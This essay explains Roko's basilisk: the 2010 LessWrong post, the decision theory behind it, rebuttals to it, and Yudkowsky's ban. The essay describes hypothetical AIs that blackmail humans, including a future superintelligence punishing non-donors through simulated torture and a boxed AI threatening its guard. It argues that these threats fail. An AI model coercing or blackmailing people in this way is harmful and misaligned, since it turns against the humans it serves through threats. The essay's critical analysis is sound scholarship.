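# Roko's basilisk and the reputation of AI risk research

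## Who was recruiting for AI risk in 2010, and the ideas they discussed

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment in which a future artificial intelligence (AI) punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it. A user named Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post and banned the topic for about five years. The story spread anyway, and journalists later used it as evidence that people who worry about AI are a cult.

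Those people were trying to interest scientists and donors in AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. When Roko posted, their effort was tiny and much of it ran through one website, which affects how much the basilisk could hurt it.

### LessWrong and the Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), Yudkowsky's research nonprofit, did most of the recruiting. It was founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. "Singularity" refers to an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. A machine better than any human at designing machines could design an even better one, which could do the same again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky feared that an AI that emerged from this process with the wrong goals would end humanity. The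 Institute wanted to work out how to build a safe one, a "friendly AI", before anyone built an unsafe one.

LessWrong came later, in February 2009. Yudkowsky started it with the long essays on bias and probability he had been writing for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. According to *History of Less Wrong*, he had made less progress on AI safety than he wanted, so he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the work required, partly to find and train people who could do it. The forum was therefore a recruiting ground from the start, even though most of its posts were about reasoning in general. A rule banned discussion of AI for the first few months, but the Institute's appeal for helpers, *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*, appeared under a special exemption.

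The readership was small, young and almost entirely male. The first survey of users, in May 2009, drew 166 responses, 160 of them from men, and the median age was 25 (*Survey Results*). Of the 128 who described their moral views, 94 were consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes. The next survey, in December 2011, drew 1,090 responses, though *2011 Survey Results* (2011) could confirm only that 519 of the respondents posted on the site. Nobody counted users in the summer of 2010, but a few hundred active users is a reasonable guess.

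The Institute was smaller still. Holden Karnofsky (2011), co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed its staff about seven months after Roko's post. His notes list four full-time employees: Yudkowsky on about $80,000 a year, Michael Vassar on $60,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey on $50,000 and Anna Salamon on $36,000. A changing group of fellows also got room and board and, in some cases, $1,500 a month. The tax data in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* show 2010 revenue of $914,898 and expenses of $644,669, a tenth of what the same organisation spent in 2024.

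Donations made up most of the revenue, at $756,002, and a few rich people gave a large share of them. Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, had given $250,000 in the year before Karnofsky's interview, which would be roughly a third of a year's donations. *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong user's review of the Institute's tax filings, found a similar pattern in 2007, when three donors supplied $323,000. The reviewer admitted to having been "out to lunch" in expecting a broad base of small donors. The same filings record a theft of $118,803 in 2009, close to a fifth of that year's receipts. The Institute would have struggled if one or two of its main donors had come to think badly of it.

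### Whom they hoped to win

Two programmes brought in new people. The Singularity Summit, a public conference that the Institute had founded in 2006 with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, featured well-known scientists as speakers, and by 2010 it earned slightly more than it cost. The 2010 Summit was scheduled for 14 and 15 August in San Francisco, a few weeks after Roko's post. The Visiting Fellows programme recruited people more directly. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (Salamon, 2009) describes how the programme brought fifteen LessWrong users together in the summer of 2009 in a big house in Santa Clara, with whiteboards and a list of projects.

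*Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), the appeal for the following summer, sought winners of mathematics competitions, founders of start-ups, people with academic research experience, and people with a background in computer science, physics or analytic philosophy. It called the task "averting human extinction" and the number of people working on it "frighteningly small". The small number was part of the pitch, since one more capable person might decide the outcome.

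Established researchers were harder to recruit. A sceptical commenter on the appeal pointed out that a panel of the AAAI, the main professional society for AI research, had dismissed worries about the singularity. Another reader found Yudkowsky's reply to the panel, in which he called its members "eminent scientists from outside the field that I work in" and suspected them of a snap judgment. He may have been right about the snap judgment, but the panel's members were leading figures in AI, and the field he placed them outside consisted largely of his own institute and its friends.

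By early 2011 the staff were spending much of their effort on this problem. Salamon and her colleague Carl Shulman were trying to publish the group's ideas in academic journals, and others were preparing papers for a conference at Google on general AI. The stated aims were prestige and contact with "the broader intellectual community". In the long run, the group wanted a team that could build a friendly AI, which would cost perhaps several million dollars a year.

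### Why one blog could affect the whole subject

In 2010, anyone who wanted to learn about AI risk had almost no university research or textbooks to turn to. Physics has both, so a silly argument on a physics forum does it no harm. David Chalmers, a well-known philosopher of mind, observed in *The Singularity* (2010) that academics had mostly ignored the subject and that discussion had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and in workshops that the Singularity Institute ran. He listed the few academic exceptions in a footnote, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had organised some events, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had held two symposia around the turn of the century. A curious scientist looking for people who worried about AI would quite likely have ended up reading Yudkowsky, on a site that he also moderated.

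Chalmers thought the neglect "a shame" and suggested the "highly speculative flavor" of the idea as a possible cause. He wrote this before the basilisk could have played any part, so academics were already resistant. His paper is also the best evidence that the recruiting could work. An invitation to the 2009 Summit prompted him to write it, he thanked Shulman and Vassar for comments, and one of his stated aims was to bring the subject to the attention of philosophers and scientists. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 above one half.

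When Karnofsky interviewed the Institute's staff, he already accepted many of its most controversial premises, including that an unfriendly AI could threaten human existence, but he doubted that the group could do anything about it. He knew little about AI research, so he looked for signs he could judge: patents, publications, commercial products and endorsements from impressive people. He found few. Many impressive people had spoken at the Summit, but hardly any had endorsed the Institute's mission. The staff cited Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. By their account, Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal, had found none, and had become a donor. Karnofsky said that talking to Tallinn might push him towards changing his mind.

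Someone reasoning this way who cannot check the argument himself has to ask whether the people making it seem sensible, and a strange public episode counts against them whether or not it has any bearing on AI. The conclusions of people like Karnofsky also mattered, since he later became executive director of Open Philanthropy, a large funder that went on to give the Institute a grant. But the doubts in his notes are about the Institute's thin record of achievement and whether it had the right team and approach, and good behaviour on a forum would not have resolved them.

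### The prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem

Besides AI, the people on LessWrong liked to argue about decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose. Roko built his post out of this material, and most of it starts from the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without talking, to cooperate or to defect:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **You cooperate** | $10 each | you get $0, the other $15 |
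| **You defect** | you get $15, the other $0 | $1 each |

You do better by defecting whatever the other player does. If they cooperate, you get $15 instead of $10, and if they defect, you get $1 instead of nothing. The same is true for the other player, so two players who reason this way end up with $1 each when they could have had $10 each.

If the other player is an exact copy of you in the same situation, the copy will choose whatever you choose, so the outcome where one player gets $15 and the other gets $0 can no longer happen. You will either both get $10 or both get $1, and cooperating looks like the obvious choice.

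Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, has the same difficulty, but only one player still has a choice to make. A very reliable predictor sets out two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque, and holds $1,000,000 if the predictor predicted that you would take only that box, or nothing if it predicted that you would take both. After the prediction has been made and the boxes sealed, you choose whether to take only the opaque box or both.

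The argument for taking both boxes is that your choice cannot change what is in them, and the two together always hold $1,000 more than the one. But people who take one box tend to leave rich, which is the argument for doing so. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, those who take one box average $990,000 and those who take both average $11,000. Taking one box comes out ahead on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Philosophers who favour taking both reply that the predictor has simply decided to reward irrational people, and that the extra $1,000 is free by the time you choose.

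### Causal decision theory and timeless decision theory

Under causal decision theory, the standard view among philosophers who work on the question, an agent should pick the act that will cause the best results. An agent who follows it takes both boxes, because the choice cannot affect the past. The agent also defects against the exact copy, because neither player's choice causes the other's, and defecting gives a better result whatever the copy does.

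Yudkowsky thought these answers were wrong, and proposed timeless decision theory (TDT) to get different ones. In TDT, an agent treats its decision as the result of a computation, and considers what would happen if that computation gave each possible result everywhere it runs. My copy and I are running the same computation, so I am in effect choosing for both of us, and $10 is better than $1. The predictor in Newcomb's problem must have run something like the same computation to foresee my choice. If the result is "take one box", the million is there. The prediction and my choice match because they have a common source, much as two calculators show the same sum, so no signal has to travel back in time.

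TDT recommends defecting against a player who will cooperate no matter what, and taking the $15. It recommends cooperating only when the other player's choice depends on the same reasoning and each player knows this about the other, which is a demanding condition. A player who only has to persuade you that it will cooperate does best to persuade you and then defect.

The forum's users did not all accept this way of thinking. In the 2009 survey, 72% said they would cooperate with a fellow user in a prisoner's dilemma, but only 42% would cooperate with a robot that cared only about paperclips. The survey also included a harder puzzle, the "counterfactual mugging". A predictor tosses a coin, you lose, and it asks you for money. It explains that if you had won, it would have paid you far more, but only if you were the kind of person who pays after losing. In the survey, 57% said they would refuse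 to pay.

Yudkowsky was interested in decision theory because of AI. A program can have exact copies, and another program may be able to read its code and predict it, so puzzles that look contrived for people might be everyday situations for machines. He worried that anyone who built a powerful AI without understanding decision theory would get a system whose behaviour was erratic or hard to predict. His own theory was unfinished in 2010. The cryptographer Wei Dai had already proposed a successor, updateless decision theory, and the Institute's fellows were trying to formalise it.

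### Coherent extrapolated volition

Decision theory is about how an AI should pursue a goal. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was Yudkowsky's proposal that the goal should be what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. Suppose a man asks for the left box because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in the right box. A literal-minded servant would hand him the left box, while one following his extrapolated wishes would hand him the box with the diamond.

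Yudkowsky wanted something similar for all of humanity, and for moral mistakes as well as factual ones. If people in 1700 had built an all-powerful machine with their own values, it might have preserved slavery forever, and he saw no reason to think the values of his own time were free of equally bad errors. The word "coherent" means that the AI would act only where people's improved wishes agree. CEV described a goal, but nobody knew how to compute it. On LessWrong, it was still the usual example of what a *good* superintelligent AI would aim for.

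### Information hazards and the word "basilisk"

An information hazard, Bostrom's term, is information that can cause harm by being known or spread. A simple example is the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, which someone could use to make the virus. The Institute applied the same reasoning to its own work. When Karnofsky asked why it had no patents or products to show, the staff said that publishing general insights about how to build AI could be dangerous, because it might help somebody build an unfriendly AI first. Karnofsky was sceptical, and thought they could gain credibility by publishing in harmless areas such as speech recognition. So there was already some tension, unrelated to Roko, between keeping dangerous ideas quiet and looking credible to outsiders.

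The danger with the virus comes from what somebody else does with the information. Science fiction has a more exotic kind of danger, in which the information harms the person who takes it in. The British writer David Langford gave the word "basilisk" its modern sense in "BLIT", a short story that the magazine *Interzone* published in 1988. The basilisk of legend is a reptile that kills with a glance. In the story, researchers have found images that the human brain cannot process safely, and anyone who sees one dies, much as a computer crashes on bad data. The word appears only in the security marking on an official document, "SECRET * BASILISK".

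Langford's main character is a terrorist who sprays one of these images, the Parrot, on walls while wearing goggles that distort his sight. The police arrest him, and in his cell he starts to remember the distorted fragments he saw. He tries not to think about them, but his mind puts the pattern together anyway, and it kills him. Older novels had used similar ideas, as Langford acknowledged, but his version caught on. Greg Egan and Ken MacLeod referred to it by name in novels of the 1990s, and *Nature* printed a sequel in 1999. By 2010, readers of that sort of fiction found "basilisk" a natural name for a thought that is dangerous to think.

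## July 2010: Roko's argument and why it fails

Roko Mijic, a prolific and well-regarded LessWrong writer, was an intern at the Singularity Institute in the summer of 2010. On 22 July he posted an essay about the strain of being a committed donor. If the Institute's work mattered more than anything else, a good person would want to give it everything, and some donors' partners had already threatened to leave them over the money. The next day he proposed a way out in "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". The basilisk is one step in that post's argument, and its core takes up a single paragraph.

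Stuart Armstrong, another contributor, had already described parts of the idea. In February he imagined an AI locked in a box that threatens to simulate its guard and torture the copies, so that the guard has to wonder whether he is one of them. In March he wrote about "acausal blackmail", a threat that works only because the victim predicts it, with no contact between the two parties. He presented it as a consequence of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT). Roko put the blackmailer in the future and made it benevolent.

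### The premises

The post is full of forum jargon and takes a lot for granted. Spelled out, the argument needs roughly these premises:

1. People succeed in building a superintelligent AI whose goal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), and nothing can rival it.
2. The AI adds up benefits and harms across everyone, as a utilitarian would. About 150,000 people die every day, so it would accept harming a few people if that brought it into existence sooner.
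3. Donations made now help to bring it into existence.
4. It uses something like TDT, so it takes account of people who predicted its behaviour before it existed.
5. Some of those people can predict it, and they fear punishment enough to give more.
6. It can still reach them. If they have died, it can simulate them, and they regard what happens to a simulation as happening to themselves.

Roko concluded that the AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) but gave less than 100% of their disposable income to reducing them. The sceptics' site RationalWiki reproduces his paragraph in its article *Roko's basilisk*.

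The AI would punish people who were already helping to reduce AI risk, perhaps "the least generous half" of them. People who ignored the risk would be safe and enjoy a world of "fun and plenty". Roko admitted that this was unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

The AI would target supporters because a threat works only on someone it can influence. Punishing a person who never considered the possibility would achieve nothing, but a person who has thought about the AI's reasoning might donate more as a result, which gives the AI a motive to threaten them. Reading the post therefore made people possible targets. Roko recognized this and warned that donors who gave more out of fear would make the AI "even more likely to want to punish" them. Some commenters complained that reading the post had put them in danger. One compared it to the deadly image in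 Langford's story, and early in 2011 another user coined the name "Roko's basilisk".

Roko also expected readers to doubt that anyone would take such a threat seriously enough to act on it. He answered that one person at the Institute had had nightmares from worrying about it.

Roko proposed the "quantum billionaire trick" as a way to escape the punishment. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky considered obviously true, everything that can happen happens in some branch of the universe, so a donor who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch. Roko argued that a donor who has firmly committed to giving all the winnings to AI research has kept their side of the bargain for the price of a ticket. When a commenter asked whether he was doing this himself, Roko answered "sure".

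### Alice and Bob

A simpler case shows why the threat looked plausible. Alice lives now, and Bob is a program that somebody will certainly run in the future. Alice knows his source code exactly. Bob will do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she hates if she did not. Alice can work this out before Bob exists, so she pays if she cares enough about what he will do.

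Whether this works depends on how Bob makes decisions. If he follows causal decision theory, he won't punish Alice, because by the time he runs she has either paid or not, and punishing her would waste resources without changing that. Alice can see this in his code, so she keeps her money. If Bob follows TDT, he notices that Alice in effect ran a copy of his reasoning when she predicted him, and that the copy made the same decision he makes now. So if he decides to punish non-payers, Alice will have expected punishment and paid, much as two copies of one program can count on each other to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

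Alice has the complete code and is certain that Bob will exist, whereas the donors of 2010 had no program, only an unfinished decision theory and a goal that nobody knew how to compute. Most of the objections come from this difference.

### Roko wanted nobody to build it

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind, not that people should donate. Rob Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, quotes the exchange in the comments that shows this. Another user had objected that threats of torture would lead a mob to storm the Institute's gates rather than bring in more money. Roko replied, "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted the Institute to replace CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk [existential risk] reducers".

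As Bensinger points out, someone who says "if P, then Q" may be arguing against P. If an AI that follows CEV would torture its own supporters, CEV is a bad goal. Roko's comments about money fit this reading, since he thought that giving more out of fear only made things worse. But he did take the threat seriously. His lottery trick is a way to satisfy the AI cheaply, and the lucky version of the donor does hand over everything. Later press accounts reversed his conclusion and presented the post as an appeal for support.

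### What the AI would gain by punishing anyone

Suppose the AI exists and is deciding whether to punish the people who held back. What it gains from real punishment is

[P(built | it punishes) − P(built | it does not)] × V − c

The first term in the bracket is the probability that people build the AI, given that it is the sort that punishes. The second is the same probability for an AI that does not punish. V is the value the AI places on existing, and c is the value it loses by punishing.

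Under causal decision theory, the AI already exists when it chooses, so the probability that it exists is 1 whether or not it punishes anyone. Under timeless decision theory (TDT), the AI can treat its policy as affecting what people did earlier, but only to the extent that their expectations depended on its actual policy.

In this example, V is 1,000,000, c is 10, and people would have a 50% chance of building the AI if nobody had ever thought of the threat.

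| | Chance they build it if it punishes | Chance they build it if it does not | Gain from punishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Donors can read its code, and the threat makes them pay | 60% | 50% | +99,990 |
| Donors can only guess, and the idea frightens them | 55% | 55% | −10 |
| Donors can read its code, and the threat turns them against it | 48% | 50% | −20,010 |

The first row is Alice's situation, where the AI gains a lot by punishing. The second row is much closer to 2010. A forum post has scared some of its readers into donating more, which has raised the chance from 50% to 55%. But they would have read the same post and felt the same fear if the AI were going to turn out harmless. Fear raises both probabilities equally, so the bracket is zero and punishing only leaves the AI 10 worse off. Even if the basilisk had frightened thousands of people into donating, the AI would have no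 reason to hurt any of them.

Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit in 2014 that two AIs that knew a great deal about each other might be able to rely on each other's threats and promises. As far as he could tell, no human, himself included, knew enough to get blackmailed this way, even on purpose.

The weak spot is the claim that the bracket is exactly zero. With these numbers, punishing is worthwhile if the two probabilities differ by more than c/V, which is 1 in 100,000, and an AI that valued its existence more highly would need an even smaller difference. It is hard to prove that a human guess has no connection with the AI's real policy, but a tiny connection could be positive or negative. The third row shows what happens if people can tell that the AI punishes and more of them react as Roko did. Nobody knows whether a credible threat of torture would create more donors than opponents.

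The loss from carrying out the torture is also likely to be much larger than 10. An AI that pursues what humanity would want on reflection should count the torture of its supporters as a terrible outcome, however little electricity it uses. Yudkowsky put the probability that a friendly AI would do this at about zero. He wrote that if some design did behave that way, he "would just build a different AI instead".

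### Bluffing, refusing and rival AIs

Even an AI that benefits from people's fear of punishment would do better to bluff, because once they have donated, it can save the resources that carrying out the punishment would take. You would need to know the AI very well to be confident that it was not bluffing, as with the other player in a prisoner's dilemma.

A victim can also refuse. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a case in which an AI trades on the stock market and a researcher can predict it perfectly because he has a copy of its code. The researcher has built a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. He can release it and demand $100 million to stop it, but will do so only if he is quite sure that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so an AI that follows causal decision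 theory pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If he foresaw that the AI would refuse, he would not release it, and the AI would lose nothing.

In his first comment on Roko's post, Yudkowsky likewise advised people to "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". Refusing helps only if the blackmailer can foresee it, but this does little to support Roko's argument, because an AI that cannot predict that you would refuse does not have a good enough copy of you to punish.

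Refusal does not have to be total, either. Yudkowsky later discussed a game in which two players must agree on how to split $10 or both get nothing. If someone demands $6 and won't accept less, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns slightly less on average than the $5 from a fair split, so making it gains nothing. He was writing about players who race to commit first, not about Roko, but the approach also applies to threats.

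In the original discussion, Yudkowsky pointed out that one could just as reasonably imagine an AI with the opposite policy. If AI A punishes everyone who failed to help it, AI B might punish everyone who did help A. Without some reason to think A is more likely than B, the two threats cancel out, and readers of the post have no reason to act differently.

The premise about simulation also causes problems. Delay matters to the AI because people die every day before it can save them. But if it can reconstruct a dead donor accurately enough to punish the donor, it can presumably reconstruct the other dead accurately enough to save them, and then the delay did far less harm. This objection does not apply to donors who are still alive when the AI arrives, since it would not need to simulate them. People who do not identify with their copies can also ignore the threat to a simulation, although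 those who worried most about the basilisk tended to identify with theirs.

The novelist Charles Stross made a different objection. If an AI improves itself many times over from a simple starting program, people alive today are only its remote ancestors. He compared punishing them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee what her descendants would do.

### The best case for the argument

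The usual defence of taking the basilisk seriously is that people on LessWrong already believed most of its premises. The RationalWiki article lists these as the prospect of superintelligence, arithmetic with very small probabilities, identity with one's copies, many worlds and TDT, and concludes that Yudkowsky and the forum advocated almost all of them but rejected the conclusion. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a post on Freethought Blogs, attributes all of them to the forum. If this is right, forum members who call the conclusion absurd also have to explain which step is wrong.

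I think they can. Roko's argument doesn't show that people in 2010 know the AI's policy well enough for their choices to depend on it, and TDT requires that knowledge but does not supply it. Support for the premises was also more mixed than the critics suggest, since the forum was split over the counterfactual mugging in the 2009 survey.

RationalWiki offers a weaker reply, that a long chain of conditions is improbable. Ten independent conditions with a 50% chance each would all hold about once in a thousand times, but most people would worry about even that small a chance of torture. A few months after the post, Roko was still talking about "1/500 type numbers". The objection therefore needs reasons to think that particular steps fail.

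The most determined defence is a later LessWrong post, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*. It drops CEV and imagines an AI that only wants to exist, so the AI's kindness no longer counts against the threat. Its main argument is that a person can understand the small part of a superintelligence's reasoning that bears on whether to punish, and does not need to model the rest. The AI could also save resources by punishing in only a few randomly chosen universes, and rival AIs that are good at acausal bargaining could presumably coordinate instead of cancelling each other out. The post notes that LessWrong users agree that the basilisk fails but disagree about why.

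These are reasonable points, and the one about resources reduces c. But a person can understand an argument for punishing people without knowing whether the AI accepts it. They would have the same thought if the AI considered the argument and rejected it. The post nearly concedes this by granting that if the AI can logically discard the reasoning, the human was wrong to find it sound. It also treats the many people still disturbed by the basilisk as a sign that the threat works, but their distress shows only that the idea frightens people, which is the second row of the table.

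Yudkowsky has confused this debate by mentioning further obstacles that he will not describe, in case somebody finds a way round them. Nobody else can check unpublished objections, so they should not count for much, and the published ones are enough to show that Roko's argument fails.

### What nobody has proved

The objections above are informal, and so is the theory behind the argument. Yudkowsky's 120-page paper on TDT postpones the formal version. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented a successor in which an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure and considers everything in the world that depends on that output. To do this, the agent needs a map of those dependencies, including those that are logical rather than causal. The paper assumes that the agent already has the map, and calls working out how to make one "perhaps the largest open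 problem" in the subject. The agent would need such a map to determine whether a donor's fear in 2010 depends on what an AI decides decades later.

Nobody has proved that TDT or its successors always resist blackmail, or that they ever give in. There is also no agreed formal account of what a world without blackmail would look like. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) reports that philosophers still disagree about much simpler cases. One is XOR blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein also analyse under another name. In this case, an AI believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and can predict the AI perfectly, sends it a demand for $100 million only if there is a scandal or the AI will pay, but not both.

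Evidential decision theory, which favours whichever act would be the best news, recommends paying, because payment would mean that there is no scandal. An AI that pays loses $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal and $150 million in the rest, or $100.2 million on average. An AI that refuses loses $0.6 million on average, from the rare scandals it could not have prevented. Causal decision theory correctly recommends refusing here, although it recommends paying in the case of the virus.

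The causal theory still has defenders. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that the theory is right to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and treats functional decision theory as an interesting alternative. This dispute matters less for the basilisk than one might expect, because an AI that follows the causal theory has no reason to punish anyone once it exists, and an AI that follows one of the newer theories has a reason only if people in the past could tell what it would do.

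People can get this wrong even with full access to the code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) examines a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against other programs whose code it can read. The program searches for a proof of the statement "if I cooperate, you defect", and defects only if it finds one. The paper proves that the program defects against everybody if it can search through long enough proofs. Critch and colleagues had made the obvious-sounding claim in 2022 that it cooperates with a partner that always cooperates.

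The reason is that "if I cooperate, you defect" is logically the same as "I defect or you defect". A proof of this statement would make the program defect, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, a statement that provably follows from its own provability is itself provable. So the proof exists, and the program finds it and defects. Experts misjudged a program whose rule fits in one sentence, which makes it harder to believe that a forum reader could deduce a superintelligence's policy from a few paragraphs.

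Other researchers are looking for ways to limit the damage from threats without first settling the theory. One idea is to give an agent a surrogate goal, something harmless that it also cares about, in the hope that blackmailers will threaten that instead. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tries this with agents based on language models. The instructions for its default agent include the reminder that "sometimes it is rational to give in to threats", so not everyone in the field takes a policy of always refusing for granted.

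### Pascal's wager

Many readers have noticed that Roko's argument resembles Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as believers even if they doubt that God exists, because a finite sacrifice is worth making for a chance of infinite reward. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler treats the basilisk as an example of implicit religion that draws on older religious arguments.

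Roko's argument and Pascal's wager both use an enormous consequence to make up for doubt about whether it will happen, and the standard reply to Pascal works against both. There are many possible gods, some of whom might punish people for believing out of self-interest, just as there are many possible AIs.

The basilisk differs from Pascal's wager more than the nickname "Pascal's basilisk" suggests. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* points out that Pascal's wager applies to everyone, whereas the basilisk threatens only people who have heard of it and accept its premises. The basilisk's punishment is huge but finite, it demands nearly all your money, and the only reward is to escape the punishment. People's bets also don't affect whether God exists, but the AI will never exist if people decline to build it, as Roko wanted.

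Some LessWrong users prefer a comparison with "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises or threatens something so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over your wallet. The forum's usual view is that you should refuse. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* objects that the basilisk is less far-fetched than the mugger's story, since the AI would come from our own planet, perhaps within decades. That makes superintelligent AI in general less far-fetched, but not an AI with this particular policy. In 2020 Roko himself compared his proposal with Pascal's wager and argued that the proposal fails for the same "many gods" reason.

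## July to December 2010: the deletion, the ban and the first warnings about reputation

Yudkowsky replied in the comments under Roko's post. After saying that he did not usually talk like this, he wrote, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." He told readers in capital letters not to think in detail about superintelligences that might want to blackmail them, because only doing so could give such an AI a motive to carry out its threat. He added that people should leave any bargain with a distant AI that was worth making to a friendly AI.

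He then announced that he was banning the post for two reasons. It might give people "horrible nightmares", as Roko said it already had at the Institute, and it might give distant superintelligences a motive to follow through on blackmail against people who thought about them in enough detail. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try thinking about them in that much detail knew enough to do it, and he was not sure that he did himself.

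The rest of the comment was mostly angry. Yudkowsky wrote that it takes real cleverness to come up with a dangerous thought, and that he was disheartened that people clever enough to do so would not "KEEP THEIR IDIOT MOUTHS SHUT". He ended by explaining, for readers who might suspect that he was as crazy as Roko, that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things".

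Yudkowsky deleted the post and the whole discussion under it, and banned the topic from the site. Later comments that discussed the argument also disappeared, although users could still complain about the ban. Commenters often did not know that their comments had been deleted, because the software still showed them the text. In the December 2010 thread under *Best career models for doing research?*, one user said they had been puzzled that nobody replied to their comment about Roko's post, in which they had asked to be told if it crossed a line. Another user called this "kinda creepy". A third thought that hiding comments this way was a normal way to deal with trolls, but impolite to people who wrote in good faith.

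### Roko leaves, and comes back

Shortly afterwards, Roko deleted his own account and his other contributions, which annoyed users whose replies had been attached to them. Yudkowsky did not ban him. Bensinger wrote in the comments under *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* that Yudkowsky should not have banned Roko, but corrected himself when a reader objected.

By December Roko was commenting again, and he sounded miserable. He had spent five years learning about the future of humanity, including time at the Institute and at Oxford, and regretted it. He now thought that most people were selfish and irrational, that anyone who tried to help them bore the whole burden and would almost certainly fail, and that the future was "an impending train wreck". He did not ask for his post back. In the same thread he argued that the people withholding dangerous knowledge were right to expect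 that releasing it would do more harm than good.

Roko also came to regret posting about the basilisk, according to the article *Roko's basilisk* on the popular-science site IFLScience. His regret is poor evidence that the argument was sound, and by 2020 he was arguing that it fails.

### Yudkowsky's reasons, in 2010 and in 2014

Yudkowsky gave a longer explanation on Reddit in 2014. He wrote that he had been "caught flatfooted in surprise" when Roko promptly posted on the public internet an idea that Roko believed would make future AIs torture anyone who thought of it. Yudkowsky said he had never considered Roko's own scenario correct, since an AI that followed CEV would not torture anyone for this. But he was afraid that some variant might work, and he saw no benefit to anyone from reading about any version of it, so he deleted the post. In Bensinger's summary, Yudkowsky deleted it because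 he wanted to spare readers the nightmares, worried that somebody might repair the argument, and was outraged at Roko.

All three appear in the 2010 comment. Yudkowsky mentioned the nightmares, and his anger was obvious. He also wrote that nobody had yet formally proved that ignoring blackmail was the right policy, so he may well have been unsure that every version of the argument failed. But he never plainly said in the comment that Roko's scenario was wrong. Anyone who read that Roko had been clever enough to have a "genuinely dangerous thought" would naturally have concluded that Yudkowsky believed him.

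Some LessWrong users think the later account plays down how scared Yudkowsky was. One of them argued under Bensinger's post that Yudkowsky must have thought somebody could plausibly develop the argument into a correct one, and that he was "genuinely scared by it". This user pointed out that Yudkowsky accepted most of the premises, and that a person who wanted to stop the argument from spreading would have a reason to lie about it. But the user mistakenly attributed the passage about nightmares to Yudkowsky, who was only quoting Roko. The inference from the premises is also weak, because Yudkowsky could accept them without accepting Roko's conclusion.

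Another user made the better point that if Yudkowsky had simply been angry with Roko, he could have shouted at him or banned him. Instead, he banned the subject and kept the ban for years. A burst of temper can explain what he did in July, but not why comments were still disappearing in December.

The strongest evidence for Yudkowsky's account comes from December 2010, when he wrote in the thread about research careers that "Roko's original post was, in fact, wrong" and that a correctly programmed friendly AI should not be a threat. He wrote this less than five months after the deletion and well before the press took an interest, so he did not make up his disbelief in 2014 to save face.

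The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Bensinger said he would be greatly surprised if Yudkowsky had seen even a 5% chance that a realistic quick fix could make the argument work on humans. The user who stressed the length of the ban guessed that Yudkowsky saw a 10% chance that some version was viable. Even a 1% chance that an idea could get its readers tortured would be a good reason to fear it. Yudkowsky probably rejected Roko's version early, as he says, but feared that somebody else might develop one that worked. In his 2014 account, he admits the fear but gives more space to his indignation and to his general rule about hazardous information.

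Yudkowsky's behaviour in July was a strange way to act on any of these reasons. If he thought somebody could repair the argument, he should not have used the post to explain publicly, in capital letters, how the threat was supposed to work, and if he did not think so, the ban achieved little. One reader found this so odd that they suspected a publicity stunt. Bensinger thought anger and time pressure had led to a hasty, dumb decision. According to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky later called removing the post "a huge mistake".

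His claim that the post could benefit nobody is also doubtful. If CEV had the flaw Roko described, anyone who might build an AI to follow it needed to know, and LessWrong was then the main place to discuss such things. Bensinger replied that someone who believes an idea endangers its readers should first raise it privately. He added that Roko could have criticized utilitarian AI using an ordinary moral dilemma about sacrificing one person to save several, which would have put nobody at risk. But there was no private list of everyone who might build an AI, and Roko had little reason to assume telling the Institute would be enough.

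### Whether the ban spared people distress

The wish to prevent nightmares is the easiest of the reasons for the ban to check, because some users described their reactions that December in the comments on *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*. One had missed the post, was glad it was gone, and resented people who kept bringing the subject up. Another had read it and said it was the only thing they knew that they wished they didn't. Several others had read it and were fine, including one who had found it "just really silly" and had already forgotten the details.

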